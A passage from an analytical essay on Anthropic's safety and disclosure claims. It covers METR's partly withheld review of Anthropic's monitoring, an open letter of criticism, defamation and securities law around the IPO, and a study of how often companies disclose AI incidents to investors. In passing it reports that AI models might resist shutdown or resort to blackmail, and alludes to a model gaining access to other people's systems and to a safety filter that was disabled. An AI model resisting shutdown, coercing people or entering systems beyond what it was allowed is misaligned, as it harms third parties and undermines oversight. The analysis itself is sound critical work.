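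An outsider could not have corrected that impression. ShotSpotter was able to send VICE the original alert and point to the sentence that the alert disproved. A researcher who suspects that Anthropic overrates its monitoring has no document to send and may not know which sentence is wrong. METR can say that the public impression is too favourable, but others have to take its word for it.

The same problem arose on a larger scale when METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance. According to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR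 wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

Anthropic has a legitimate reason to withhold details that would help rivals build stronger models faster, since that could add to the danger. Examples of failed monitoring might also show people how to evade it. But a company can withhold evidence for either reason and still say whether it supports or weakens the company's claims. Anthropic could have stated in the public version that the withheld examples reflected badly on its monitoring.

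METR's agreement with the overall rating would help Anthropic show that the rating was reasonable if California challenged it under SB 53. Anthropic would find it harder to defend a specific claim about how well the monitoring works if it had counterexamples.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised the November statement. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

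The phrase "not a safe AI company" is an opinion. Nobody could prove it false in court, because there is no agreed standard for what makes an AI company safe, and the critics disclosed their main reasons. The variety of signers also supports treating it as opinion, since a safety researcher and an accelerationist are unlikely to mean the same thing by "safe". A thousand signatures are therefore evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not of any particular failing.

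A small change of wording could alter the legal position. "Anthropic switched off its monitoring in July" is a checkable factual claim. A former Anthropic engineer who called the company unsafe without giving reasons might also imply that he had seen something the public had not. Anthropic would almost certainly count as a public figure, so it would also have to prove actual malice.

In support of the opinion, the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic did change its policy, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That does not settle whether the change was wrong, and Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

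The critics also said that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that errors could pass from one generation of models to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic saying that it would lose to rivals if it failed. The critics' word "racing" is a fair description of that plan. Without denying these facts, Anthropic could reply that a company can warn about a race and still think it safer to take part.

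Amodei had made much the same argument in October, in reply to Calvin. He said a company can raise the industry's standards only if it is among the leaders, and he listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. For example, it had its first Mythos-class models in February but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He also accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, and said a company of Anthropic's size ought to face harsh criticism almost daily.

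Amodei's response was better than a legal threat because he gave facts that others can check, conceded some points and left the overall judgement to his readers. But his list does not refute the charge about the dropped commitments, because a company can make expensive sacrifices for safety and still break a promise.

### What the share offering changed

Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement, Form S-1, on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, which Tesla's investors failed to do. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care,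 but the company cannot.

As the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*, section 11 also creates liability for leaving out a fact that the rules require, unlike the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue in that case. *Omnicare* was a section 11 case, so its rules on opinions would apply to a sentence such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate". The statute that shields many corporate forecasts from private suits does not apply to initial public offerings.

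Damages under section 11 depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price of $83. On 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to *Fortune*, so a buyer who still held them would have had nothing to recover. People harmed by one of Anthropic's models cannot sue under section 11 unless they also bought shares.

Securities law also restricts what a company says around an offering, to stop it from promoting the shares outside the official documents. Once it has filed, it can generally make written offers only through a prospectus or other documents that meet the SEC's rules. It can still publish ordinary factual information for its customers. Companies usually remain cautious about what they say for 25 days after the offering, which for Anthropic means until mid-December.

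A long post on 18 November arguing that Anthropic was the safest developer could have looked like an attempt to sell shares. A company therefore has good reason to answer critics briefly during an offering, and its silence is poor evidence that it has no answer. But an offering does not excuse a company from warning anyone whose systems a model has entered, or from correcting a known error in the prospectus.

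### Seventy thousand words of warnings

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate.

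Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger, because Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. The section's length does not resolve his objection, because a reader can find almost any warning in 70,000 words but may not be able to tell which ones worry the company most.

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders might misuse people's data, because Facebook allegedly knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

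Anthropic avoided the most obvious version of this mistake. It warned that models could gain access to other people's systems, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. It also described the Chinese espionage campaign whose speed it had first overstated. NDTV Profit paraphrases a more doubtful passage as warning that safeguards such as automated classifiers may be out of date or "inadvertently disabled". Two months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed the eleven-month gap in one of its filters. If it left the gap out of the filing, investors could argue that "may" was a half-truth. Anthropic could reply that the gap was already public and too small to matter to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

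Now that its shares are listed, Anthropic must also file quarterly and annual reports. American companies must announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but that rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so it would not normally cover an attack by Claude on someone else's systems.

### 1,901 incidents and what companies told investors

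In November 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues published evidence on how well such filings capture the harm AI does. They selected 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents on their list, choosing those for which a company involved had filed an annual report before the incident and another periodic report after it. They sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and checked whether the company had warned investors about that type of risk.

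| | Company had disclosed the risk type before the incident | Company had not |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not disclose it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

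The researchers tested whether this gap arose because some companies disclose more risks than others. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents a thousand times. By chance, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 29% of the harms to society, but they actually did so for 1%. Allmendinger and colleagues think the most likely reason is that nobody in particular can sue over such harms, so they cost the company little and investors have no reason to care.

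Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the warnings are mostly general, and only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

Even these figures overstate how much the companies disclosed, because a single vague sentence about AI errors could count as disclosure of hundreds of different failures. But failing to disclose a risk does not necessarily break the law, since the risk may not have been material. The news coverage behind the incident databases is also skewed towards large companies and the English-speaking world. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to label most of the material, and a human coder closely agreed with it on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

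The study omits Anthropic and OpenAI because both were private, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Under the study's rules, Anthropic can enter the sample only for incidents that happen after its first annual report, due in 2027, so the attack on the maintainer's project will never be included.
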